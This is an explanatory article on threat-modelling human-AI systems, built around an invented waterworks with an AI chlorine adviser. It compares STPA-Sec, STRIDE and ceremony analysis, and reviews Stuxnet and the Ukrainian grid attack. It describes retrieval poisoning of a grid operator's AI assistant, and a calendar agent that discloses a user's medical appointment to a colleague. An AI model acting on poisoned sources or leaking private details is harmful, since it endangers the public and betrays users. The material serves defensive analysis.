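# Securing human-AI systems as sociotechnical systems

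## People, machines and surroundings as one system to secure

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, machines, procedures and physical surroundings that together produce a result none of them produces alone. Examples include a hospital ward and a power grid with its control room. It is a human-AI system if the people in it share the work of making or carrying out decisions with at least one AI model. Securing such a system means keeping attackers from causing a loss, which is an outcome its owners have declared unacceptable, such as unsafe drinking water.

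Much security work is component security, which protects one part of a system at a time. Engineers harden a network or try hostile inputs on a model, and they judge the result by testing that part alone. But the parts also act on one another through links. A link is anything that passes between two parts and changes what the receiver does, such as a sensor reading or a supervisor's approval. An attacker who controls a link may not need to break either of the parts it connects.

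Authors differ over how much to count as part of the system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) includes only humans and technology in its definition, and *The Missing Variable* (2025) adds the organisation around them. The 2022 guidance *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes procedures, facilities and even things that occur in nature. For a waterworks, the broadest definition is the practical one, because a storm that muddies the river changes how much disinfectant the water needs.

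### Coal mines and the origin of the idea

The concept dates from 1949, when the social scientist Eric Trist and other researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London were looking for ways to raise output in British industry without much new capital. Coal was then the chief source of power, but Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity in the newly nationalised mines lagged behind mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a trainee at the Institute and former miner, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, had formed largely self-governing groups whose members swapped tasks and shifts. Accidents were rare there and productivity was high, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the industry's usual problems.

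In 1951 Trist and Bamforth published an account of how the mechanised longwall method had affected miners. In older "hand-got" mining, a small team did the whole job at a short face. The longwall method spread the men along a much longer face and split the work over three shifts. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, no team or person could see the entire task any more, and quarrels and blame followed even though the method was more efficient.

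A later Tavistock study quantified this. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall panels at neighbouring pits, with the same coal-cutting technology and nearly the same number of men (38 and 41). On the conventional panel, the men belonged to 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. On the "composite" panel, all 41 men shared a single pay note and rotated among the tasks. The conventional panel reached 67% of its estimated potential output and the composite panel reached 95%. Their absence rates were 20% and 8.2% respectively.

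Much of the difference came from work that one group made for another, which took up about a quarter of all working time at the conventional face. The mine paid cuttermen by the yard, so a cutterman could earn well and still leave coal that the filler had to dig out. Fillers set roof supports without much thought for the pullers, who had to move the equipment forward on the next shift. The comparison covers only two panels, and the conventional one had poorer haulage, which the 67% does not adjust for. But the haulage was poor partly because managers kept taking men off its upkeep to help faces that had fallen behind.

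Trist proposed treating a workplace as a combined social and technical system whose results depend on how well the two parts fit together. This led to the design rule of joint optimisation, which Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, explain as not optimising either part in isolation. They add that early practice treated technology and procedures as fixed, whereas an AI system can act with some autonomy and produce outputs that nobody predicted. Trist and his Tavistock colleagues wanted to improve work and increase coal production, and did not consider attackers. Security researchers study the same combined system, but must also account for someone who deliberately looks for places where the parts fit badly.

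### An invented waterworks

The example from here on is an invented waterworks, and all the figures for it are invented too. It supplies a town of 60,000 people. It takes water from a river, and a pump adds chlorine to disinfect the water. Microbes and dirt use up part of the chlorine, so the dose has to leave enough to protect the water on its way to the taps. Too little chlorine can make people ill, and a large excess is also harmful.

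An AI adviser reads the sensors and the written maintenance notes and proposes a dose every fifteen minutes. The operator on shift accepts or rejects the proposal and sets the pump. The AI is not connected to the pump. The AI's supplier updates the model remotely. The system also has a safety interlock, a separate device that forces the process into a safe state regardless of the main controls. This interlock stops the pump if the dose goes above a fixed maximum, but it has no minimum dose setting.

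Eight links join these parts.

| Link | What passes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors to AI | Readings of flow, cloudiness and chlorine | The dose the AI proposes |
| Notes to AI | Entries by maintenance staff and contractors | How far the AI corrects a reading |
| AI to operator | A proposed dose with a short reason | The operator's decision |
| Operator to AI | Acceptance or rejection, sometimes with a comment | Later proposals |
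| Operator to pump | The dose setting | The chlorine that enters the water |
| Sensors to operator | The same readings, on a separate screen | The operator's own picture of the water |
| Supplier to AI | Model updates | How the AI turns any input into a proposal |
| Colleagues to operator | Shift handovers, phone calls, advice | What the operator believes and whom the operator trusts |

Only the link from operator to pump directly affects the water. An attacker who works through the other seven links therefore needs the operator to change the dose wrongly or fail to change it when necessary. The AI and the operator's screen draw on the same sensors, so an operator who checks a proposal against the screen is re-examining the same evidence rather than consulting an independent source.

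### What to protect, and from whom

NIST's guidance defines security as freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. NIST's glossary entry for *security* also lists several competing definitions, some of which equate security with three properties of information: confidentiality (nobody sees it without authorisation), integrity (it stays accurate and complete) and availability (an authorised user can access it on demand).

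At the waterworks, a thief who copies the dosing log breaches confidentiality. This doesn't change the water, but the log may help someone plan something worse. Falsifying a chlorine reading breaches integrity, and freezing the operator's screen is an attack on availability. All three terms describe information, but the most important loss here would be safe water. An operator could misread a badly laid out proposal and set a dangerous dose even though nobody had stolen, altered or blocked any information. The definition in terms of loss also covers that case.

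NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. At the waterworks, those points are the sensor cabinets by the river, the supplier's update channel, the form on which contractors type their notes and the telephone. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) argues that human biases enlarge the attack surface, and describes two ways of exploiting weak attention. An attacker can rely on a tired person to overlook something, or send many feints to hide the real attack and delay the operator's response.

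A threat model narrows this down. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of both the attack and the defence. In practice, a threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach, and which protections stand in their way. Two threat models of the same waterworks can differ greatly. In one, a dismissed contractor still has a login, but only for the maintenance notes. In another, a foreign intelligence service has broken into the supplier's systems and can alter the next model update. Closing old accounts would stop the contractor but not the intelligence service.

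### Why sound parts can make an unsafe whole

Security is an emergent property, which NIST defines as one that is meaningful only when attributed to the whole. The chlorine pump can be tested for accuracy on its own, but whether the town's water will stay safe under attack depends on the pump, the AI, the operator, the supplier and how they interact. NIST therefore treats the verified correctness of an individual function as useful evidence about system security that is "insufficient alone". The Ware Report, which a US Defense Science Board task force wrote in 1970 and which NIST's guidance quotes, had already warned that software safeguards would not be enough without physical, personnel and procedural ones.

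The strength of this claim depends on the definition of emergence. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* uses a strong definition, under which emergent behaviour cannot be deduced or explained from the behaviour of single components. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use a weaker one, under which an emergent property has a compact description at the level of the whole and a needlessly complicated one at the level of the parts. The weaker definition is enough for security. After an incident, investigators can often trace the damage from part to part, but they could still have missed the problem beforehand if they had only tested each part by itself.

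Kroll and colleagues draw on decades of accident research, which has repeatedly found that accidents happen even when no component has failed, and apply this finding to AI. A model's benchmark scores and its robustness to altered inputs are properties of a component. They are necessary, but they do not establish that the system around the model is safe. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for using it in the airliner. In the airliner, the subsystem differed in important ways that the pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. The tanker record was evidence of safety only under the tanker's conditions. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, makes the related point that neither safety nor security is the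 same as reliability, since a part can meet its specification every time in a situation for which the specification is wrong.

Those are accidents, and the clearest worked case of an attack comes from Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *SoK*, they imagine an electricity transmission company that has bought an AI assistant to help with incidents, maintenance planning and operating decisions. The assistant retrieves information from engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the layout of the grid, vendors' advisories and internal procedures. An attacker corrupts one of these sources upstream. During a stressful period on the grid, the assistant retrieves the corrupted document and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator is short of time, weary of alerts and missing some of the facts, and the recommendation looks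 consistent with procedure, so the operator accepts it.

Even without damaging any equipment, the switching action may alter protection settings or the assumptions behind power dispatch in ways that put more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays containment. Thapa and colleagues point out that a conventional list of attack types would classify parts of this event separately, for example as data poisoning and operator deception, without explaining how they combine. They propose a framework of five risk dimensions to address this. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) similarly describes how AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as giving answers, can amplify people's misplaced trust, and how people's fatigue or over-reliance can spread a failure from agent to agent.

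The waterworks can fail in the same way. Suppose the works aims for 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre in the water that leaves it, and the sensor correctly shows 0.6 (all these figures are invented). Normally the AI would propose a higher dose. But the dismissed contractor has used the old login to file a false note that the sensor has read 0.4 too low since its last service. The supplier designed the AI to allow for known sensor faults, so it estimates 1.0 and proposes a lower dose. The proposal looks sensible and includes its reason, so the operator checks that the note exists and accepts. The pump delivers the dose the operator set, and the interlock does not stop it because it guards only against too much chlorine. When the sensor reading falls to 0.4, the AI adds its correction and calculates that the water is exactly on target, although the town is drinking water with half the intended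 chlorine.

A part did fail in both stories, a document source in one and a forgotten login in the other, and a system with fewer such weaknesses gives an attacker fewer ways in. But the forgotten login belongs to the maintenance office, and no test of the dosing equipment would have included it. The sensor, the pump and the interlock would each have passed inspection that day, and the AI and the operator both followed their instructions for handling a maintenance note.

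Three disciplines study different parts of that path. Industrial control security studies how to protect operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or run physical equipment, while keeping that equipment running. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on learning systems through their inputs, training data or outputs, and defences against those attacks. Human factors research studies how people perceive, judge and act when they work with machines, and how the design of displays and tasks affects the mistakes they make.

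## Mapping losses, decisions and feedback

The path from the contractor's false note to unsafe water is hard to foresee, though easy to follow afterwards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) is a method for finding such paths in advance. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced it in *Systems thinking for safety and security* for mixed teams of security, operations and domain experts. The team starts with the outcomes that the owners cannot accept, works back to the decisions that could produce them, and considers particular attacks only near the end.

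### Control, feedback and false beliefs

STPA-Sec applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to security. Engineers use STPA to look for hazards in aircraft, vehicles and other safety-critical systems. Both methods are based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen. Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, the brakes fail, so the car doesn't stop and hits the car in front. *An STPA Primer* (2013) traces this view from the domino model of the 1930s to the Swiss cheese model of 1990, in which each safeguard is a slice and an accident happens when the holes line up.

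An engineer who sees accidents as chains of events will make the parts more reliable or add another barrier. This works well for brakes, but less well for software that correctly implements a faulty specification. The Swiss cheese model also treats barriers as independent, which *An STPA Primer* calls highly unlikely in any real system. For example, the AI's proposal and the operator's screen are not independent, because they rely on the same sensors.

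In STAMP, losses come from inadequate control. A controller is a person or machine that takes control actions, which are commands or decisions that change the process it is responsible for. It chooses these actions using a process model, which is its representation of the state of that process, and feedback keeps the model up to date. If the process model is false, a competent controller will reason sensibly from it and still choose the wrong action. The operator who accepted the contractor's note chose a dose that was sensible for the water the note implied but wrong for the real water, so more training in dosing would not have helped.

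The water is equally unsafe whether the false belief came from dirt on a sensor or a contractor's lie, which is the main argument for analysing safety and security together. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes accidents and attacks as arising from the same design flaws, with malicious intent as the primary difference. That difference still matters because an attacker, unlike dirt, can wait for a storm and also corrupt the reading that the operator would use as a check. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the best-known case of a deliberate mismatch between belief and reality.

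### Working through the steps

The team first writes down the losses, which for the waterworks are people falling ill from the tap water and the town having no water. *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems* (Khan, 2019) tells analysts to assume at this point that an attacker is already inside and to ask what the worst possible result would be. This keeps the first meeting focused on losses rather than on defences such as firewalls.

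The next step is to identify the hazards. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. The usual STPA-Sec term for the same idea is "vulnerability". Suppose the waterworks treats anything below 0.5 or above 2.0 milligrams per litre as hazardous (these limits are invented). Water at 0.4 might harm nobody while the river is clean, but it still counts as a hazard because the river might not stay clean.

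The team restates each hazard as a constraint that the system must enforce. Water leaving the works must contain at least 0.5 milligrams and no more than 2.0. The interlock helps to enforce the upper limit, but the team has found, before considering any attackers, that no device enforces the lower one.

The team then draws the control structure, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The operator sits above the pump, and sensor readings go back up to the operator. The AI is harder to place because its proposal is only advice, but that advice changes the operator's process model, so the team draws it as an input to the operator. Above them are the supplier, who changes the AI through updates, and the managers, who open and close accounts. On this diagram, the forgotten login is a missed control action, because nobody closed the account when the contractor left.

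For each control action, the team looks for contexts in which it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action:

- The controller takes the action when it is harmful.
- The controller does not take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops the action too soon or continues it too long.

Khan finds the contexts by tabulating the variables in the controller's process model. For the operator, these might be the chlorine level (low, on target or high), the river (clear or muddy) and the pump (running or stopped), which gives twelve combinations. The team marks each combination in which raising the dose, or not raising it, would create a hazard.

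When listing unsafe control actions, it is easy to confuse contexts with causes. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) analyses the command that starts a ship's ballast pump, which moves water in or out of a tank to keep the ship balanced. It lists 17 unsafe control actions, but several are causes, such as an outside hacker taking over the engine controller, which appears under both "performed" and "not performed". "Starting the pump when the tank is already full enough" gives a context instead. That action is dangerous however an attacker gets in, whereas a list of causes needs rewriting whenever attackers change their methods.

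In the last step, the team writes scenarios to identify causes. Some scenarios explain why a controller would take an unsafe action, and others explain how a correct action could go wrong before it reaches the process. The security analysis differs from the safety analysis at this step because it includes deliberate causes. Khan lists false or altered commands, false or altered feedback, equipment knocked out of service, and delayed or dropped messages. In Khan's small example, a sprinkler system starts late because someone has fed its controller false readings. The remedy is a fire extinguisher that works without the controller, maintenance staff who look after it, and managers who make sure they do.

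### "Raise the dose"

The table applies this to one control action at the waterworks, the operator's decision to raise the dose. Every detail and figure is invented. The last column marks where the sensor links to the AI and to the operator depend on the same corrupted sensor.

| Unsafe control action | Deliberate scenario | Accident with the same effect | Same false sensor data on both links? |
|---|---|---|---|
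| Raising the dose when it is harmful | Chlorine is already at 1.8. An intruder at the sensor cabinet makes the sensor read 0.5. The AI proposes more chlorine and the operator agrees. | Dirt builds up on the sensor | **Yes**, chlorine |
| Not raising the dose when it is needed | Chlorine has fallen to 0.6. The contractor's false note leads the AI to treat it as 1.0, and the operator leaves the dose alone. | A technician files a genuine note under the wrong sensor | No. Both links carry the true reading, but the note explains it away |
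| Raising the dose too late | A storm muddies the river. An intruder on the network replays the previous hour's readings, and the operator reacts an hour late. | A faulty data connection repeats old values | **Yes**, cloudiness and chlorine |
| Stopping the higher dose too soon | A caller posing as the water laboratory says the river has cleared. The operator goes back to the normal dose while the river is still muddy. | The operator mishears a colleague at shift handover | No. The screen still shows muddy water |

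To guard against changed or replayed readings, the waterworks needs a measurement that doesn't pass through those sensors, such as a hand test of tap water. With the false note and the false phone call, the screen is correct, but the operator disregards it because the note or the caller seems more reliable. A way to check who wrote the note or who is calling would help more there than additional sensors.

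The first scenario can also end in an underdose. If the sensor keeps reading 0.5 whatever the operator does, the operator may keep raising the dose until it passes the fixed maximum. The interlock then stops the pump, which ends the overdose but leaves the town with no chlorine at all, even though every device has worked as designed.

Khan found a comparable gap on a gas turbine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's power plant. In one scenario, an attacker reprograms the turbine's controller so that it opens the gas valve after the flame has gone out. Gas collects and explodes inside the machine. The protection system does not respond because its designers had not provided for that state.

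### STRIDE on the same waterworks

Most security teams would start with the data instead. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE in 1999 to classify threats. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The analyst draws a data flow diagram, which maps where data enters, moves and is stored, then goes through the six categories for each element of the diagram or for each interaction between elements.

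An engineer examining the link from the maintenance notes to the AI would ask whether someone could pose as a technician, alter a note, or deny having written one. They would also ask whether an outsider could read the notes, block the form, or use a notes-only login to reach something more powerful. Applying the six categories to eight links gives 48 prompts, which a competent engineer could work through in a day or two. The engineer would probably notice that a thief can copy the dosing log and that someone could tamper with the supplier's updates. A team using STPA-Sec could easily overlook the log, because no control action at the waterworks depends on keeping it secret.

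The dismissed contractor is a harder case for STRIDE. The contractor uses a real name and a password that still works, so this is not spoofing in the ordinary sense, and the contractor still has permission to file notes. An alert analyst might class the false note as tampering and ask why the account is open. But none of the six categories would lead the analyst to work out what a correction of 0.4 does to the dose, or to notice that the interlock has no minimum. STRIDE also has no natural category for a truthful proposal that an operator misreads because of its layout.

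In a review of threat-modelling methods, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University reports that STRIDE produces fairly few false positives but misses fairly many threats. On the ship, Sahay and colleagues combined STRIDE with ratings for impact and likelihood. They rated spoofing, tampering and denial of service as high risks for the engine controller. They rated no threat to the ballast pump itself above medium, because an attacker would have to get through several other systems or be on board. They recommend using the threats from STRIDE as input to STPA-Sec, which seems right because an analyst can go in one step from "someone could tamper with this reading" to "then the operator would raise the dose when it is already high".

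### People as parties to a protocol

Ceremony analysis, which Carl Ellison set out in 2007, extends the analysis of protocols between computers to include people. A protocol specifies who sends which message, in what order, and what the receiver checks before going on. In a ceremony, people are parties to the protocol alongside the machines, and the messages include what appears on a screen, what people tell each other, and physical objects that carry data, such as a key card. Protocol designers often leave a step to be done "out of band", for example by telling the user to confirm a code by phone. A ceremony includes that phone call in the design, and the analyst has to show that it is secure.

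The analyst writes the case of the false note as a ceremony with four messages. The contractor logs in to the form, the form passes the note to the AI, the AI sends the operator a proposal that cites the note, and the operator looks up the note, finds it, and accepts the proposal. The analyst then records what each receiver can conclude. From finding the note, the operator can conclude only that somebody with a working login wrote it, not that the author still works there or that anyone tested the sensor. No message in the ceremony carries that information, so even a careful operator could not have told the false note from a true one.

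The bogus laboratory call exposes the same flaw, since the operator cannot recognise the laboratory. Of the three methods, ceremony analysis is the most direct way to find this kind of flaw. STPA-Sec would show that the operator has a false process model, and STRIDE would show that someone can spoof the caller. Ceremony analysis also shows which check is missing and who would have to make it.

Ceremony analysis is weaker on the physical side. It doesn't model how fast chlorine decays or how long under-chlorinated water takes to reach a tap, and it would not reveal that the interlock lacks a minimum. If an intruder alters a sensor inside its cabinet, all the later messages can still follow the ceremony correctly. The analyst also has to make assumptions about how people carry out their steps. A ceremony is not secure if it depends on people never skipping a step, since an operator at the end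 of a night shift may click "accept" without looking anything up.

### Does STPA-Sec find more?

Supporters of STPA claim in *An STPA Primer* that safety analysts using it find all the causes they would find with other techniques, and more. For security, the method's developers expected a formal comparison with real red teams (people who play the attacker) to be finished by spring 2014. The red teams were to use traditional techniques such as attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the ways of reaching it. No result seems to have been published.

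The closest thing to it is the wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran at the Software Engineering Institute. The imagined system was a drone swarm guarding a base's perimeter. An AI agent and other AI models did most of the work, so one human operator could supervise the whole swarm. The defending Blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The Red team, which knew little about how Blue's system worked internally, designed attacks with a modified form of STPA-Sec.

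Red produced 21 potential attacks, of which 20 were relevant. Blue had anticipated 10 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. Dressing intruders as friendly troops failed because the real troops carried markers that the drones could recognise. A simpler attack worked because the drones automatically investigated anything ambiguous. Red created ambiguous signals to lure a drone away from the real threat, and Blue had no defence. It remained undecided, pending a practical test, whether patterned patches would hide a person from a vision model.

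Blue foresaw nearly half of the attacks that a capable opponent devised. Many of the opponent's attacks exploited interactions between parts of the system, including one that overwhelms the human operator with alerts from many drones. This breadth has some value because, as Walsh and colleagues note, red teams for generative AI have tended to focus on the model and lose sight of the system. But both teams used STPA-Sec, so the exercise can't show whether a Blue team using STRIDE would have anticipated more of the attacks or fewer.

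Two studies from 2019 compared STPA-Sec alone with STPA-Sec plus an addition, and the addition helped in both. In *A STAMP-based ontology approach to support safety and security analyses*, Pereira, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) gave two systems engineers the same list of 60 hazardous control actions for a wireless device that updates an aircraft's navigation databases and software. One engineer wrote scenarios with STPA-Sec alone, while the other also had a software tool that suggested known kinds of attack.

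The engineer without the tool identified 47 threat scenarios and left 16 of the 60 control actions unaddressed. The engineer with the tool identified 78 and addressed every control action. Each arm had only one person, so the difference could reflect the people as much as the tool, and Pereira and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. The details are more persuasive than the totals. The extra scenarios included nine denial-of-service attacks, and the engineer without the tool mentioned being unfamiliar with one type of attack that the other engineer had covered more fully. STPA-Sec helps an analyst find the right decisions to worry about, but the analyst still has to know how attacks work.

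Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, tried adding five other modelling techniques to STPA-Sec on a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo boat. A data flow diagram revealed five further threats, most of them concerning missing encryption between components. Descriptions of how someone might misuse the system added two, an attack tree and a business process diagram added one each, and a language for modelling social relationships added none. The study covers only one case, and the analysts had already studied the boat.

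Yu et al. give a reason to expect the same elsewhere. In a water cooling system, an analyst using STPA-Sec will ask when "increase the water flow" is the wrong command. The method does not prompt the analyst to ask whether someone can intercept or alter the command on its way to the valve, or whether an outsider can read data unrelated to control. Khan's scenarios do include altered commands, so a well-informed team can cover part of this gap, but the team has to think of such attacks without prompting from the method.

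*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) shows that better experiments on threat analysis are possible. It had 45 students use either STRIDE's element-by-element version or its interaction-by-interaction version. It found no significant difference in precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) or productivity, but could not show that the two versions were equivalent. No experiment of that kind appears to have compared STPA-Sec with STRIDE, so the claim that STPA-Sec finds more threats has little support. There is a much stronger case that it finds different threats, and a waterworks that can afford to use both methods should do so.

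### AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) calls STPA a potentially powerful analysis tool for AI, partly because it can cover losses that occur even when every component works properly.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and turns the analysis into rules that a machine can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts by moving meetings and emailing the people involved. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, in explaining why, tells a colleague about the appointment. No attacker is involved, and reading the calendar and sending an email are each harmless on their own.

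Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA. They list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then treat the opposite of each value as a loss. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. They use these losses to derive requirements and then precise rules. One rule treats the details of an event as private from anyone not attending it, and requires every email to omit whatever is private from its recipient. A separate program that the agent cannot bypass would check each action before it happens. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones, and ask the user about doubtful ones.

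They tested the idea in Alloy, a modelling language whose software tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found ways for private data to leak. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The test used a model of an agent, not a running one, and the guarantee depends on correct labels, so if a tool labels a private event as public, the rules will let it through. At the waterworks, the equivalent would be a rule that no note can change the AI's correction of a sensor until a second person has confirmed the note. That rule would have stopped the contractor, unless the second person confirmed notes without checking them.

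### Time, completeness and ranking

All this takes a lot of expert time. Khan's turbine study covers one control action by one controller, and Khan asks the audience to imagine repeating it for all the others. The aircraft device that Pereira and colleagues studied had 60 hazardous control actions, though it was essentially one new way of updating software. The waterworks table has one scenario in each row, where a real team would want several. If the works had ten control actions and the team wrote three scenarios for each of the four kinds, it would have 120 to discuss. Those discussions would need the people who run the plant, because they are the ones who know it well enough.

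One response is to hand part of the work to a large language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it found include emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors and attributing two parts of the same analysis to different versions of the model. An attacker could also tamper with the description of the plant to steer the analysis away from a weak point. A waterworks that uses such a tool should add it to the control structure and treat the engineer who reads its reports as the controller it influences.

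However long analysts spend on the list, they can't prove it complete, because nobody has a formal model of the whole system, including its people, to check it against. In the wargame, Red listed "drone becomes uncontrollable" as a hazard, but Blue did not. STPA-Sec makes some omissions easier to spot because it links each scenario to an unsafe control action, each unsafe control action to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss. A reviewer can therefore notice a hazard with nothing written under it, but is less likely to notice that a hazard is missing from the list.

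STPA-Sec also doesn't rank threats by likelihood. This is defensible, because nobody knows the probability that a particular contractor will turn hostile, and a made-up number can do more harm than none. In their STRIDE analysis, Sahay and colleagues gave many of the threats a "medium" likelihood based on general assumptions about the ship's defences. But a team with a limited budget has to choose which threats to address first, and some evidence suggests that thinking about priority early helps. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared an industrial team using ordinary STRIDE with another using a variant that concentrates on the most important risks. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the other team 13. Reviewers judged 15 of the 27 too vague to assess, which left 12 correct threats against 13. Four of the STRIDE team's correct threats were high priority, compared with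 eight of the other team's. With only two teams, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Without likelihoods, a team can set priorities by the severity of each loss and by how many scenarios one defence would stop. Blue did something similar in the wargame by prioritising defences that worked across several scenarios. At the waterworks, an independent chlorine test would come first because it guards against both the altered sensor and the replayed readings. Closing the contractor's account stops only one scenario, but the waterworks should do it today, before ordering the test kit, because it takes ten minutes and the contractor has a grudge and a working password.

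## Limiting what the AI can do to the physical process

Closing the account stops the contractor, and a hand test catches some false readings, but sooner or later a bad dose will get past both the AI and the operator. Engineers who secure industrial plants plan for that day. They decide first which physical states must never occur, then arrange the equipment so that those states are hard to reach whatever commands arrive. At the waterworks, those states are chlorine below 0.5 or above 2.0 milligrams per litre. (All the waterworks figures below are invented.)

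Working in this order also lowers the standard that the AI has to meet. Nobody can promise that a model will never accept a false note, but the waterworks can tolerate a model that an attacker sometimes fools if the worst dose the pump can deliver takes four hours to become dangerous and somebody tests the water every two hours.

### Levels, zones and conduits

Plant engineers usually sort a plant's computers by the Purdue model, a hierarchy with the machinery at the bottom and the offices at the top. Level 0 is the sensors, pumps and valves. Level 1 is the controllers that read the sensors and run the machinery automatically. These are usually programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small, rugged computers. Level 2 is the screens operators use to supervise one process. Level 3 is the systems that serve the whole site, such as a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are business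 networks, with email and accounts. An attacker who gets in by email starts near the top and has to work down through the levels to reach the machinery.

On 3 December 2025, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), ASD's ACSC (its Australian counterpart) and seven other government agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on AI in industrial plants that uses the same levels. The guidance places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3. It places large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant. A predictive model at level 1 might spot an odd reading inside a controller. One at level 3 might forecast when a pump will need repair or recommend a setting to an operator.

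The waterworks adviser doesn't fit into a single level. It recommends doses, which is level 3 work, but it also reads notes that contractors type on the office network at level 4, and its supplier updates it from outside the hierarchy. Because the adviser connects these levels, someone whose login gave access only to a form could change the chlorine in the water.

The levels describe what equipment does. IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial control security, adds boundaries by grouping equipment with the same security needs into zones. Communication paths between zones are called conduits. The owner lists every conduit, specifies what may pass along it and blocks everything else. Two devices at the same level can belong in different zones. For example, the interlock and the pump controller are both near the bottom of the hierarchy, but the interlock needs its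 own zone because it has to keep working if the pump controller fails.

| Waterworks zone | Equipment | What may come in |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The interlock, with its own chlorine sensor | Nothing from any network. Changes need a physical key |
| Control | Pump controller, process sensors, operator's screen | Dose settings that the operator types in |
| AI | The adviser and a separate display | A copy of the readings, maintenance notes, supplier updates |
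| Office | Notes form, email, accounts | Ordinary traffic from staff and contractors |

The conduit from the control zone to the AI zone should carry data one way only. A unidirectional gateway enforces this in hardware, typically with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can travel back even if the software is faulty. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise prefer pushing data out of the plant network to giving an AI lasting access to it. At the waterworks, the AI's proposals therefore appear on a display beside the operator's screen, and the operator types in the dose, which takes a few seconds every fifteen minutes.

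The gateway stops an attacker who has taken over the AI from commanding the pump. A contractor's false note can still affect the pump without passing through the gateway, by misleading the operator into entering the wrong command.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

Stuxnet contained two attacks on the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which many accounts conflate. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs both from the malware's code and from what was known of the plant. The older attack targeted the Cascade Protection System, which isolated failing centrifuges and vented excess pressure. The malware sat inside the controller, between the real signals and the legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and any automatic alarms showed a healthy process. Meanwhile, it closed the valves through which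 gas normally left.

Separate pressure controllers should still have opened the exhaust valves. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that the malware falsified the calibration of their sensors, so the controllers registered any pressure as normal. The attack kept accurate sensor readings from the operators, and the same falsification would also have disabled the protection system.

The later attack drove the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. The malware suspended the legitimate program instead of replaying recorded readings, so any screen that read speeds from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last normal values. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. Listening is a crude check,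 but it did not depend on the infected controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend the same kind of check for AI, in which staff learn to test its output against other sensors, including their own senses.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain because nobody has published how many controllers it infected. The outcome of the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid is clearer. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) describes how intruders entered three regional electricity companies through emailed documents, stole passwords and spent at least six months learning the systems. On 23 December they took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and used the control screens to open circuit breakers. At least 27 substations went offline and about 225,000 customers lost power. Malware gave the intruders access and delayed repairs, but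 they caused the outage with ordinary operator commands.

Here the attackers broke the link from the operators to the equipment. To keep it broken, they overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so that operators could not have closed a breaker remotely even from a recovered workstation.

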